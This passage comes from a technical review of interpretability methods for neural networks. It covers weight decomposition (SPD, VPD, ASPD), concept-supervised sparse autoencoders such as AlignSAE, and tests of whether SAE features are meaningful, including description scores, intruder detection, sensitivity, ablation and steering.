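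SPD recovered both steps. It used one subcomponent for each query and key matrix and one for the first layer's value matrix, which determines what information moves. It used 11 for the second layer's value matrix, with about five active at a time. Christensen and Smith think this is because the matrix has to distinguish 128 possible tokens, which a single direction can't do cleanly.

The reconstructed output was almost perfect, but the first layer's attention pattern had a KL divergence of 0.385 from the original, compared with 0.002 in the second layer. This may be harmless, because attention becomes uniform where SPD marks no query or key subcomponent as needed, and most first-layer positions in this task have no effect on the answer.

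SPD was then used to decompose GPT-2 small on only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. It needed 96 subcomponents in total. In the first MLP, two were active only on parts of Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". Suppressing one athlete's directions in the original weights made the model much less likely to predict his sport and had little effect on the other sentence.

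With only two sentences of text, a decomposition can create a new circuit in weights that those sentences don't use. Christensen and Smith recognised this risk and added losses computed with only some of the matrices replaced at a time, which makes such a circuit harder to sustain.

They suggest they may have found where GPT-2 stores these facts. The evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that the first MLP helps identify the name and a later layer recalls the sport. Removing the early step would prevent the recall under either explanation. After the edit, the model could still name Tiger Woods as the most famous golfer. They take this to show that it stores the two directions of the fact separately. But that prompt doesn't contain the word "Woods", so a subcomponent that responds to "Woods" would have had nothing to respond to.

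### Larger models and an outside test

Bushnaq and colleagues wrote in their post that the approach was "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". They had decomposed 28 million weights, leaving out the matrices that translate between tokens and activations. Even at this size, the decomposition took a lot of computation. It trained on about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the model itself, but training the much larger causal importance network alone took about twice as much computation as training the model, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight and token.

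*Weights Read and Write Features* reports an outside test of VPD on larger models, using one weight matrix from each of GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B. On Gemma, a language model picked the intruder among five texts 20% of the time with VPD components, which is no better than guessing, and 62% of the time with ASPD, the method the paper proposes. Pairs of VPD components also tended to be active on many of the same tokens, with an average overlap of 0.44, compared with 0.03 for ASPD.

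ASPD learns the components of a weight matrix together with a sparse dictionary for the model's activations. Each dictionary feature switches one component on or off. If g is 1 for the components that are on and 0 for the rest, the components have to reproduce the matrix's own output:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_c g_c\,(v_c^\top x)\,u_c \approx Wx$$

The paper argues that VPD does badly in deep models because its main training signal comes from the final output and must pass back through every later layer. Adding this formula's local error to VPD improved its scores, which supports the argument, though ASPD still did better.

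An overlap of 0.44 suggests that the VPD run on Gemma failed to separate components at all. The method or the settings could be at fault. Bushnaq and colleagues say that a new model usually requires retuning several settings, and that too much weight on the importance penalty makes a decomposition collapse. The test also used a single matrix, while VPD on the small model decomposed all 24 together. The result counts against the claim that VPD is nearly ready for larger models, though it doesn't prove that VPD can't work on them.

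ASPD scores better, but it doesn't require its components to add up to the original weights or to withstand removal in any combination, because losses for these properties gave mixed or negative results in tests. Without those requirements, ASPD is much closer to a transcoder, which the paper treats as a special case of its approach. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether components of a large model can be easy to describe and still meet the requirements, which were the reason for decomposing weights.

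### What should have a short description

A short explanation can predict the right output and still omit most of the computation. After "The princess lost", the four-layer model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that still predicts "her" when all the others are removed. Six were enough, and with only those six the probability rose to 0.895. They form two paths that a person can follow. One carries the information that a princess is female to the next position, and the other responds to the verb and makes a pronoun more likely. The same six predict "her" after "The lady lost".

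But when an adversary could put back any of the other subcomponents, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six subcomponents show one way to produce the word but not how the model keeps other words from becoming more likely. When the search required the subcomponents it kept to withstand adversarial masks, it kept 150, and the worst masks found then reduced the probability only to 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that many published circuits, found without an adversary, probably leave out important parts too.

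Even the set of 150 subcomponents doesn't match the model, since on its own it gives "her" a probability of nearly 1, compared with the model's original 0.586. The search rewards a high probability for the right word, not a close match to the original probability, so it can discard the subcomponents that made the model less certain.

A complete list of subcomponents might still not explain what they do. Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish between short descriptions of the activations, of the weights in use, and of the computation. SAEs and transcoders are designed to find short descriptions of activations, and VPD is designed to find them for the weights in use. But people want to understand the computation, which includes everything that happens at the nonlinear neurons between the weight matrices. A short description of the weights is only a proxy for a short description of the computation.

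An example from the hypothetical spam filter shows how far the two can differ. Let one number x, such as the evidence of a payment request, pass through 100 neurons to a single output:

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{100} w_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_i x + b_i)$$

The matrix leading into the neurons has rank one because every neuron receives the same x, and the matrix leading out has rank one because every neuron feeds into the same output. Two subcomponents can therefore describe all the weights, apart from the offsets b. Depending on the weights and offsets, y can be a straight line, so that more evidence means a higher score, or it can bend up and down 100 times. Both cases involve two subcomponents with equally many numbers, but the first computation takes one sentence to explain and the second may need a table.

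The frequency penalty corrects one way in which rank fails to measure simplicity, and Bushnaq and colleagues expect there are others. They have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is and regard finding one as an open problem. In a preliminary study of how subcomponents combine at MLP neurons, the interactions tended to be simpler than in the worst case. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest this may be a side effect of training, since it is hard to make many subcomponents removable if they all interact, but they call the evidence far from definitive.

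## Using human concepts as supervision

When researchers already know which concepts matter, they can label examples of them and train chosen features to match the labels. This is a more direct inductive bias than description length, output matching or weight decomposition, which all select features without reference to human concepts.

Labels get around Locatello and colleagues' impossibility theorem. In the example with brightness b and size s, brightness labels distinguish b from the mixture (b − s)/√2, because b predicts them perfectly while the mixture explains only half of their variance.

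But labels determine only the features that are labeled. Suppose brightness b is labeled and size s is not, and let s′ equal s on bright images (b > 0) and −s on dark ones. Then s′ has the same distribution as s and is independent of b, and b and s′ together still determine the image. A network could therefore output the correct brightness but give s′ instead of the size.

Labels can also counteract absorption. In the spam filter, an absorbed request feature stays off on invoices, so it misses a fifth of the labelled payment requests. A loss on the labels penalises the dictionary containing this feature, even though that dictionary has the lower L0.

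*Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) warns that a linear classifier can separate the labelled examples of a concept and still find a direction that mixes the concept with correlated factors. For example, if every payment request in the training data also mentions a deadline, the labels don't show whether the classifier has learned to detect payment requests, deadlines or both.

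### Concept bottlenecks and supervised dictionaries

Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues proposed for image classification in 2020, build the labels into the network. The network first predicts a list of named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predicts the class from that list. This produces a new network rather than explaining an existing one. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) also consider the method too heavy an intervention to scale easily to large models.

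A supervised dictionary does not change the network. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a book to someone, where the right answer is "Mary". They described each sentence by three attributes: the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first. The features in their dictionary represent values of these attributes.

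To test whether the dictionary's reconstruction â was sufficient, they put it in place of the activation a and checked how strongly the model still preferred the right name. To test whether it was necessary, they kept only what the reconstruction leaves out, added to the average activation:

$$a \;\longrightarrow\; \mathbb{E}[a] + (a - \hat{a})$$

If the model then performs as badly as it does with only the average activation, the reconstruction contains the information the task depends on. The supervised dictionary did well on both tests, and changing a few of its features was enough to edit a name or its position.

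SAEs also found interpretable features for this task but gave less control over the model. They tended to miss an attribute that the model used if another had a slightly larger magnitude, a problem Makelov and colleagues call feature occlusion. They also split two-valued attributes into many more than two features. Labels prevent both problems, but only because three attributes cover nearly everything relevant in these sentences, and earlier research on the circuit had shown which attributes to label. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests could overlook a useful dictionary built on other concepts.

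### Named slots and free slots

AlignSAE labels a few features and leaves the rest free, so that the SAE can still reconstruct what the labels don't cover. Yang and colleagues invented 1,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on biographies of these people and on questions about them, then froze it. They recorded the activation at each question's last token, just before the model answers. Each question is about one of the six attributes, or relations, which is its label.

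The SAE has six named slots, one per relation, and 10,000 free slots. Training has two stages. For 100 passes through the data, the SAE learns to reconstruct activations without labels. For another 500, it trains on five losses together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + 10^{-3}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + 10^{-2}\,\mathcal{L}_{\perp} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$$

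The first two are the usual squared error and an L1 penalty on the free slots. The other three are, for a question about relation r whose answer begins with the token t,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\log\frac{e^{z_r}}{\sum_{r'} e^{z_{r'}}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\perp} = \sum_{r'}\sum_{j}\mathrm{Cov}(z_{r'}, z_j)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}} = -\log V_r(t \mid z_r)$$

The alignment loss is small when the slot for r is much stronger than the other five. The decorrelation loss discourages any free slot j from rising and falling with a named one. For the value loss, a small extra network V_r predicts the first token of the answer from the strength of slot r alone.

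The alignment loss makes the slots compete, which suits questions about exactly one relation but would be a poor choice for concepts that occur together. If someone labelled an overdue invoice "invoice", the loss would push down the slot for payment requests and so train the model to show absorption. A separate yes-or-no loss for each slot would avoid this.

The losses that Yang and colleagues report don't support their claim that the value loss guarantees that each slot predicts the actual answer and not merely the relation. In the run for which they list every loss, the value loss ended at 3.41, which means the extra network gave the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 3%. This is unsurprising, because a single number would have to identify one of 341 universities.

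### Reading and steering with the slots

The slots worked best in the middle layers. The table compares layer 6 with layer 0, counting a slot as correct when it is the strongest of the six, so random guessing would be correct 16.7% of the time.

| | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct slot, test questions | 23.8% | 100% |
| Correct slot, questions with new wording | 16.5% | 91.2% |
| Successful swaps | 4.0% | 84.7% |
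| Squared error of the reconstruction | 0.000065 | 0.074 |

In a swap, Yang and colleagues ask the model about one relation and add the decoder direction of another relation's slot, multiplied by a strength α, to the activation. When they asked for a person's birth date and added the university slot's direction, the model answered "Wesleyan University". A swap succeeds only if the answer is correct for that person. The slot's direction is the same for everyone, so the model itself must be retrieving the person's university.

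At layer 6, swaps succeeded 54% of the time with α = 1, 85% with α = 2 and 23% with α = 10. The abstract gives 94.8%, but about 85% is the safer figure because it appears consistently in the detailed results. In three quarters of the failures at α = 2, the answer was still the right kind of thing, such as a university but the wrong one.

Yang and colleagues also tried 91 relations from a public database of facts. The correct slot was strongest for 98.7% of training examples and 75.7% of examples with new wording or people. Guessing would be right 1.1% of the time. Naming more concepts seems feasible, although this test measured only whether the slots could be read, not whether they could steer the model.

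### The effective number of features

To measure how far a concept is spread over several features, Yang and colleagues average each feature's strength over the examples of concept c and divide by the total, which gives a share B for each feature k. The effective number of features then uses the same formula as Bereska and colleagues' estimate, but for one concept at a time:

$$\mathrm{EffFeat}(c) = \exp\Big(-\sum_k B_{c,k}\ln B_{c,k}\Big)$$

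Four equal shares give a score of 4. With shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.030 + 0.138 = 0.168 and the score is about 1.18.

The score can reveal a fault that slot accuracy misses. Suppose three slots have strengths (2, 1, 0) on the first concept, (0, 1, 0) on the second and (0, 1, 2) on the third. The strongest slot is always correct, but the middle slot is equally active for every input, so it doesn't distinguish the concepts. The effective number of features for the first concept is 1.89, well above 1.

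AlignSAE scored about 1 from the middle layers onward, while an ordinary SAE scored in the hundreds or thousands. This comparison greatly exaggerates the difference because Yang and colleagues define AlignSAE's shares over only the six named slots. Its score could therefore never exceed 6, however much of the concept remained in the free slots.

The ordinary SAE's score also reflects features for everything else in the question. Suppose the SAE had one perfect feature for birth dates, with 20% of the total strength, and spread the other 80% evenly over 1,000 features for people's names. It would score about 414, even though the birth-date concept isn't fragmented.

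The abstract's claim of a 9-fold to infinite improvement in disentanglement is based on another measure, the difference in how much the two most informative features reveal about a concept. The infinite improvement comes from dividing AlignSAE's score of 0.173 with six concepts by the ordinary SAE's score of 0.000.

### Fixing the concepts in advance

AlignSAE still has to learn when each named slot should be active. In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) specify this before training. They wrote about 1,500 prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 from a list of concepts such as hair colour, pose and location, so they knew which concepts each prompt contained. Each concept has a block of ten learned numbers, which is shared by all prompts containing that concept and set to zero in the others.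 Training adjusts only these numbers and a decoder, with no encoder or sparsity penalty.

For a prompt with the set of concepts S, the reconstruction of its embedding (the vector that represents the prompt inside the generator) is

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{k \in S} v_k, \qquad v_k = W_k\,\sigma(y_k)$$

where y_k holds the ten numbers for concept k, σ is an activation function such as ReLU, and W_k is the matching part of the decoder. Neither y_k nor W_k depends on the prompt, so each concept always adds the same vector v_k. The method therefore amounts to a linear regression of the embeddings on the concept labels. One number per concept would allow exactly the same reconstructions as ten. El Harzli and colleagues suggest larger blocks as a way to separate concepts more finely, but in this version larger blocks can't represent anything new.

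Adding and removing these vectors worked for simple edits. El Harzli and colleagues changed hair colour in more than 50 images, including combinations absent from the training prompts, and judged by eye that every change succeeded. Some edits also altered other parts of the image.

This design loses much more fidelity than AlignSAE. Two prompts with the same labels get the same reconstruction, so any unlabelled differences between them are lost. The method also can't detect which concepts a new prompt contains. El Harzli and colleagues describe, but didn't train, a version with an encoder. That version multiplies the encoder's output by a mask built from the labels, so it still requires the concept labels in advance.

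### What the free slots have to carry

Six named slots can cover at most six of the 768 dimensions of a GPT-2 activation, so AlignSAE's free slots have to reconstruct almost everything else. When Yang and colleagues skipped the unlabelled first stage of training, the reconstruction loss rose from 0.026 to 0.041 and the sparsity loss became about 13 times as large. The named slots still worked almost as well, and their accuracy on held-out questions rose slightly, from 95.4% to 97.0%. The first stage therefore mainly benefits the free slots.

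The free slots keep the ambiguities of an ordinary SAE. Squared error and an L1 penalty shape them, and the labels don't indicate how to divide what the named slots don't capture. The free slots can therefore still split or absorb concepts, or differ between training runs. Someone who reads only the named slots can ignore this, but those slots cover only six questions and leave the rest of the activation unexplained.

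Information about a named concept can also stay in the free slots. The decorrelation loss measures only covariance, and a free slot can have zero covariance with a named slot and still reveal the concept. Suppose a free slot has strength 1 when the concept is absent, and strength 0 or 2 with equal probability when it is present. Its average is 1 either way, so the covariance is zero, but the concept is present exactly when the strength is not 1.

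The decorrelation loss may also harm free slots that represent related concepts. If deadlines and payment requests often occur together, a deadline feature in the spam filter should correlate with payment requests, but the loss penalises that correlation.

It is unclear how much the labels worsen reconstruction. Yang and colleagues attribute the higher error in the middle layers to the slot structure, but they trained the same six slots at layer 0, where the error was about 1,100 times smaller. Activations can also differ greatly in size between layers, so the raw errors aren't comparable. Their other comparison is between training with and without the first stage, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the labels either. Measuring that effect would require comparing the error on the same activations before and after the second stage, preferably along with the increase in CE loss. They report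 that the model predicted held-out questions better, with lower perplexity, when activations passed through the SAE with no slots changed, whereas a faithful reconstruction would have left perplexity unchanged.

### Decodable but unused

The main objection to concept supervision is that a network can contain information it doesn't use. The spam filter's later layers ignore capitals, but AlignSAE could still use labels for capitals to learn a slot that correctly indicates whether each message contains them and has no effect on the filter's decisions. None of AlignSAE's five losses would penalize such a slot, because none of them uses the network's later layers, and even the value loss trains a separate predictor.

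In Yang and colleagues' second task, AlignSAE identified relations reliably but gave little control over the model's answers. They trained GPT-2 on 20 relations between 60 people, with questions such as who is the classmate of Barbara's mentor. The model had to name the mentor first and then the classmate. The correct slot was strongest at both steps every time, but swaps succeeded in at most 7.86% of cases, compared with 1.5 to 2.7% for an ordinary SAE. A linear probe also identified the relation almost perfectly, but steering with its directions worked less well than steering with AlignSAE's.

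A similar gap appeared while that model was training. Slot accuracy levelled off early, but accuracy on validation questions stayed low for many epochs before it jumped. For a time, the slots could identify relations that the model couldn't yet use reliably on new questions.

Removing a loss can also leave a model that does well on reading but poorly on steering, or the reverse, so neither measure can substitute for the other. Without the decorrelation loss, the correct slot was strongest for 69% of questions with new wording in the six-relation task, but only 5% of swaps worked. Without the value loss, slot accuracy fell almost to chance, while 72% of swaps worked, though only at a strength of 100. The drop in slot accuracy is hard to explain, because the alignment loss trains slot accuracy directly.

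One reply is that researchers can test separately whether the network uses a direction, as the swaps do. The swaps worked 85% of the time on single relations, with the model supplying facts about the right person, which is good evidence that later layers respond to the slot directions. But adding a direction shows only that the network can respond to it. To show that the network relies on the direction for ordinary questions, researchers need to remove it, as in Makelov and colleagues' necessity test.

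Yang and colleagues suggest that swaps rarely succeed on two-step questions because a swap changes one token's activation in one layer, while the second answer depends on attention to many earlier tokens. This is plausible, and swaps at several positions and layers could test it. Until someone does, the 7.86% success rate could mean either that the swap was too narrow or that the model doesn't use the slot's direction.

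Finally, someone might want the slots only as controls, whatever the network does by itself. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the one-to-one match between slots and relations is a product of their training and may not reflect how the model represents relations. That is acceptable for steering if the steering works, but it doesn't justify claiming that an active slot shows which relation the model is using. The capitals slot, likewise, would be active on every message in capitals whether or not the model used the capitalization.

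### When a feature can match a human concept

Even perfect labels can't make a feature match a concept that its encoder is unable to isolate. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) work out when a match is possible. They treat a human concept as the set of inputs it applies to, and a feature as the set of inputs on which it is active. Learning the concept means making these two sets agree.

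Their conditions for ReLU features use the convex hull of a set, which is the smallest region that contains all its points and every straight line between them. If D is the set of inputs outside the concept, a single feature can match C exactly only if

$$\mathrm{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{\mathrm{Conv}(D)} = \varnothing$$

and several features that must all be active can match it only if

$$\mathrm{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{D} = \varnothing$$

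where the bar adds the boundary points of a set. Both conditions are also sufficient if the researcher can choose the features freely, but they don't guarantee that training will find them.

In the earlier example of concepts at positions 1, 3 and 5 on a line, no single ReLU feature can isolate the middle one, but two can if one fires above 2, the other fires below 4, and the concept counts as present only when both fire. No number of features combined this way can match a concept that covers 1 and 5 but not 3, because the convex hull of 1 and 5 includes 3. Matching that concept requires an "or", which counts it as present when either of two features fires.

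On artificial data, the best single ReLU feature for a concept surrounded by others had an F1 of 0.405, while seven features that had to be active together reached 0.887. So a feature that looks like a mixture by itself can be necessary for matching a concept cleanly. An AlignSAE slot is a single feature, so it will not fit a concept with the wrong shape, such as one surrounded by others, however many labels there are.

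Zhang and colleagues also compared the features of 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with human concepts, in this case the first letters of tokens. For each letter, they took the narrowest feature that fired on 70% of the tokens beginning with it. Only 5% of these features matched their letter. The feature for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and the features generally seemed to represent something like "this letter near the start".

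A slot trained on the label "begins with b" would match the human category. If the network itself uses the broader category, the slot would be easy to name but would describe the network less accurately than the unlabelled feature does. The comparison can't show which category the network uses, because the SAEs could have produced the broader one.

### Labels as a test

Researchers can also train an SAE without labels, then use labels to check its features. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this for the image networks CLIP and DINOv2 in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, using labels for bird attributes and for objects in everyday scenes.

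Klotz and colleagues allow up to three features per concept and count the concept as present when any of them fires. This makes the test fairer to SAEs that have split or absorbed a concept. In the spam filter, an absorbed request feature that fires on 80% of payment requests and nothing else has an F1 of 0.89. Adding the invoice feature, which covers the other 20%, raises the F1 to 1. Larger dictionaries offer more chances for accidental matches, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

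Since a match could still come from a correlated attribute or the background, they also used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. The features for "striped" should switch on and those for "plain" should switch off. The score is

$$\mathrm{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

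where each Δ is the average change in whether any matched feature is active, for the added and the removed attribute. A perfect response to the new belly gives 1 − (−1) = 2, and no response gives 0.

All the SAEs matched the concepts much less closely than supervised linear probes on the same embeddings did, so the embeddings contained information about the attributes that the SAEs hadn't isolated in a few features. Larger dictionaries often improved the match but weakened the response to edited images. For TopK SAEs on the bird pictures, matching improved up to 2,048 features, while the TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes.

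They call a good response to the edited images causal alignment, but the test measures how changing the picture affects the feature, not whether the feature affects anything later in the network. The capitals feature would pass an equivalent test on pairs of messages that differ only in capitals, so the test doesn't answer the main objection. It also depends on the annotations, so a feature gets no credit for capturing a real pattern that nobody labelled.

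### Concepts nobody thought to label

Concept supervision needs a list of concepts, but researchers often look inside a network to find out which concepts should be on the list. El Harzli and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. Peng and colleagues distinguish tasks in which a concept is the input, such as detecting whether a text mentions dogs, from tasks in which it is the output, such as finding out what makes a headline popular. They favour SAEs for the second kind, where the aim is discovery.

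When the concept is known, ordinary SAEs have done poorly compared with simple methods. Peng and colleagues cite a study of 113 classification tasks in which classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. In another study, with 500 concepts, prompting and fine-tuning steered a model better than SAE features did. SAEs do poorly partly because their features are computed from the activations, so they can't contain more information about a concept than the activations do.

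The same reasoning applies to labelled slots. Anyone with enough labels to train a slot could train a probe on the activations instead, with far less effort. A slot is worth the extra work only if it steers the model better, as AlignSAE's did on the two-step questions, or if training it also yields a useful description of the rest of the activation.

A probe needs labelled examples, so it can't be trained on a concept nobody has identified yet. To find out what makes headlines popular, researchers trained an SAE on headline embeddings, selected the features that predicted clicks and had a language model describe them. They could then label headlines for each described concept and use those labels, instead of the SAE, to test whether the concept predicted clicks. The feature's mistakes matter less here because the labels replace it. A feature that misses a fifth of all payment requests is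 a bad monitor, but it may still help researchers notice that payment requests are worth labelling.

Peng and colleagues also cite work that used SAE features to find what predicts human ratings of language model responses. One finding was that raters often preferred toxic responses. Someone who had thought of this possibility could have tested it with labels, but a list of concepts drawn up in advance might well have omitted it.

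Some researchers will reply that the most important problems, such as steering a model away from a known behaviour, involve known concepts, a view Peng and colleagues acknowledge. They also don't rule out SAEs for such problems, where recent results have been better. Researchers can combine the two approaches by using an unsupervised SAE to find candidate concepts and then using labels to fix their boundaries. But a concept that the SAE has absorbed or never isolated may not be among the candidates, so the final list would still depend on the inductive biases of the unsupervised stage.

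## Testing whether a bias has made features more meaningful

Training a method on a measure usually improves its score on that measure, whether or not its features become more meaningful. End-to-end SAEs match the network's output well, and AlignSAE's slots match their labels, but both are trained to do so. A test gives better evidence if it wasn't used to train the models or to choose between them. Which tests meet this condition depends on the inductive bias.

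| Inductive bias | What training or selection already rewards | A more independent test |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest description | Few bits at an acceptable error | Whether features fire reliably on new text |
| Faithfulness to the output | The right output with all active features in place | Whether removing one feature has the effect its description suggests |
| Weight decomposition | An unchanged output when unneeded parts are missing | Whether editing a needed part has the predicted effect on new text |
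| Concept supervision | Agreement with the labels | Whether the network relies on the labelled feature |

### Descriptions written and scored by language models

The most common test is the description score, which measures how well a language model can predict a feature's activity from an automatically generated description of the feature. SAEBench includes a version of this test. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) calls SAEBench the de facto standard set of tests for SAEs.

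The score is hard to interpret without knowing what guessing would score. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) used 20 new texts per neuron, ten that activated it and ten that didn't, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The neurons of an ordinary small language model scored 56.5%.

An even split between texts that activate a feature and texts that don't makes broad descriptions look accurate. Suppose a feature fires on one text in 1,000, and the language model accepts 90% of the texts that activate the feature and 10% of the others. The score on an even split is 90%. In ordinary text, fewer than 1% of the accepted texts would activate the feature, because texts that don't activate it are so much more common.

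A feature can also score well while missing much of its concept. In the hypothetical spam filter, 10% of messages ask for payment, and the absorbed request feature fires on all of them except the invoices, which make up 2% of messages. The description "asks for payment" fits every message that activates the feature and only about 2% of those that don't. The feature would score about 99%, although it misses a fifth of payment requests.

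### Intruder detection

In intruder detection, which Bushnaq and colleagues used on their transcoders, a judge tries to find the one text in a set that doesn't activate the feature. The judge can be a person or a language model and doesn't need a description of the feature. With the usual five texts, guessing succeeds 20% of the time. Over 100 trials, the standard error of a guesser's score is 4 percentage points, so a score of 25% would be weak evidence that the other texts have anything in common.

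A poor description can't lower this score, but a feature with two unrelated meanings can still score well. Suppose a feature fires equally often on overdue invoices and Portuguese greetings, and the judge sees four such texts and an intruder. In the table, the judge always picks a text that resembles none of the others.

| Activating texts | Probability | Chance of finding the intruder |
|---|---|---|
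| Four of one kind | 1/8 | 1 |
| Two of each kind | 3/8 | 1 |
| Three of one kind and one of the other | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The expected score is 1/8 + 3/8 + 1/4, or 75%. The test is also easy to pass if the activating texts share something trivial, such as a language or a punctuation mark. Intruders that nearly fit make the test harder. For the request feature, these could be messages that mention money without asking for any.

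As with description scores, the choice of activating texts matters. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) used a related test of how easily a judge can tell a feature's texts apart from others. On the language model Gemma 3 4B, individual neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the texts were those with the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the texts came from the whole range of activations.

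### Whether a feature fires when it should

A feature's sensitivity is the probability that it activates on new text of the kind it is supposed to detect. One way to measure it is to collect texts that fit the feature's description and count how many activate the feature. If few do, the feature may be insensitive or the description may be inaccurate.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid this ambiguity by leaving out the description. They give a language model 15 short texts that activate a feature and have it write ten similar ones. The sensitivity score is the share of these ten that activate the feature. Adding an automatically generated description to the prompt lowered this share in early trials, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

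One test used a Gemma Scope SAE with a million features. Of the 1,347 features with a description score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. Each sensitivity is a rough estimate because it is based on only ten texts. A feature that fires on 80% of similar texts would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time, so chance may explain some of the 82, but it is very unlikely to explain many of the 23.

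The low scores could also have arisen because the generated texts were poor imitations. To check this, people compared texts with a feature's real examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. So the low scores seem to be due to the features rather than the generator.

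Larger SAEs had lower average sensitivity, which adds to the evidence that a bigger dictionary isn't automatically better. To get usable examples, Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and features that stopped firing on shortened text. This removed 51% of features from Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 features and 79% from those with a million. If the excluded features are less reliable than the rest, sensitivity declines more steeply with SAE size than the results show.

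The generated texts can miss absorption. The absorbed request feature never fires on invoices, so its examples contain none, and a model that imitates those examples closely may not write any. The feature could then get a perfect score. A test based on the description "asks for payment" would include invoices and expose the gap, so the two versions complement each other. Both need a check on false alarms, because a feature that fires on everything has perfect sensitivity.

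### Removing a feature

None of these tests shows whether the network uses a feature. To find out, researchers usually remove the feature's contribution from an activation and run the remaining layers:

$$a \;\longrightarrow\; a - z_i d_i$$

Here z_i is the feature's strength and d_i is its direction. Removing almost anything changes the output a little, so the test needs controls of similar strength.

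Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, applied this test to features that respond to a single word and its variants. These features are convenient to test because the expected effect is definite. Removing one should lower the network's score for its word. In 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and SAE, removing these features lowered that score significantly more than removing control features did.

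Many of these effects are small. For features that respond to nouns, the average score fell by 0.063, which would reduce the word's odds by about 6% if no other score changed. For features that respond to numbers, it fell by 0.522, which would reduce the odds by about 41%. The scores were also measured where the feature is active, usually at the word itself, and text seldom repeats a word immediately. The results show that later layers respond to these features, but not that the network needs them to predict ordinary text.

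Removing a feature from a late layer had a larger direct effect on the word's score than removing one from an early layer, but removing an early feature disrupted the following layers more. A test that measures only the final output could therefore undervalue early features.

The results also depended on the SAE. For the same words in the same Gemma models, features from BatchTopK SAEs had larger effects on later layers than features from Gemma Scope. Cho and colleagues could not identify which difference in training was responsible. Researchers therefore have to repeat a causal test when they change the dictionary, because the result describes the network and dictionary together.

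### What activates a feature and what the feature does

A feature can have a clear trigger and a large effect, but that effect can vary from one time to the next. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) looked for such features in three SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. They gave the model tasks it could solve only with information in the prompt, such as copying a word that followed an earlier pattern, and selected features that were active on nearly all of a task's prompts.

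In one task, the prompt assigned labels to arbitrary words. Hoang and colleagues reduced accuracy on this task from 100% to 18.4% by removing nine selected features from a TopK SAE. When they instead removed nine randomly chosen features of similar frequency and strength, accuracy averaged 93.6% over 20 random choices.

They then removed each feature separately in different contexts and compared the changes in the scores for all possible next tokens. If Δ_i is the list of changes in context i, the average agreement across n contexts is

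$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne k}\cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k)$$

C is 1 when removal always pushes the output in the same direction, and about 0 when the directions are unrelated. For example, removing a feature that helps copy a word might lower the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. If 64 prompts each involve a different word, and the 64 effects are equally large and at right angles to each other, C is 0 and the average effect is an eighth as large as each effect. A test that averages effects over prompts would miss most of what this feature does.

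Only three of the 239 features that Hoang and colleagues selected from the prompt-based tasks had a consistent direction of effect. Features involved in recalling which country a city is in were often more orderly, with effects limited to a few directions, but only 25 of the 10,632 with enough data had a single consistent direction. The proportions depend on thresholds that the researchers chose, and more than half of the features in both groups fitted none of their categories. Even so, a description based on what activates a feature is a poor guide to what removing it will do. A causal test should measure the total change in each context before looking for a common direction.

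### Whether descriptions predict steering

Amplifying a feature is another causal test, and it is closer to how people use features to control a model. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five architectures and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they took 100 features and added each one's direction v to the activation x:

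$$x \;\longrightarrow\; x + \alpha\, m\, v$$

Here m sets the scale, for example the feature's maximum strength, and α is the steering factor. They chose α on five instructions and tested it on five others. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

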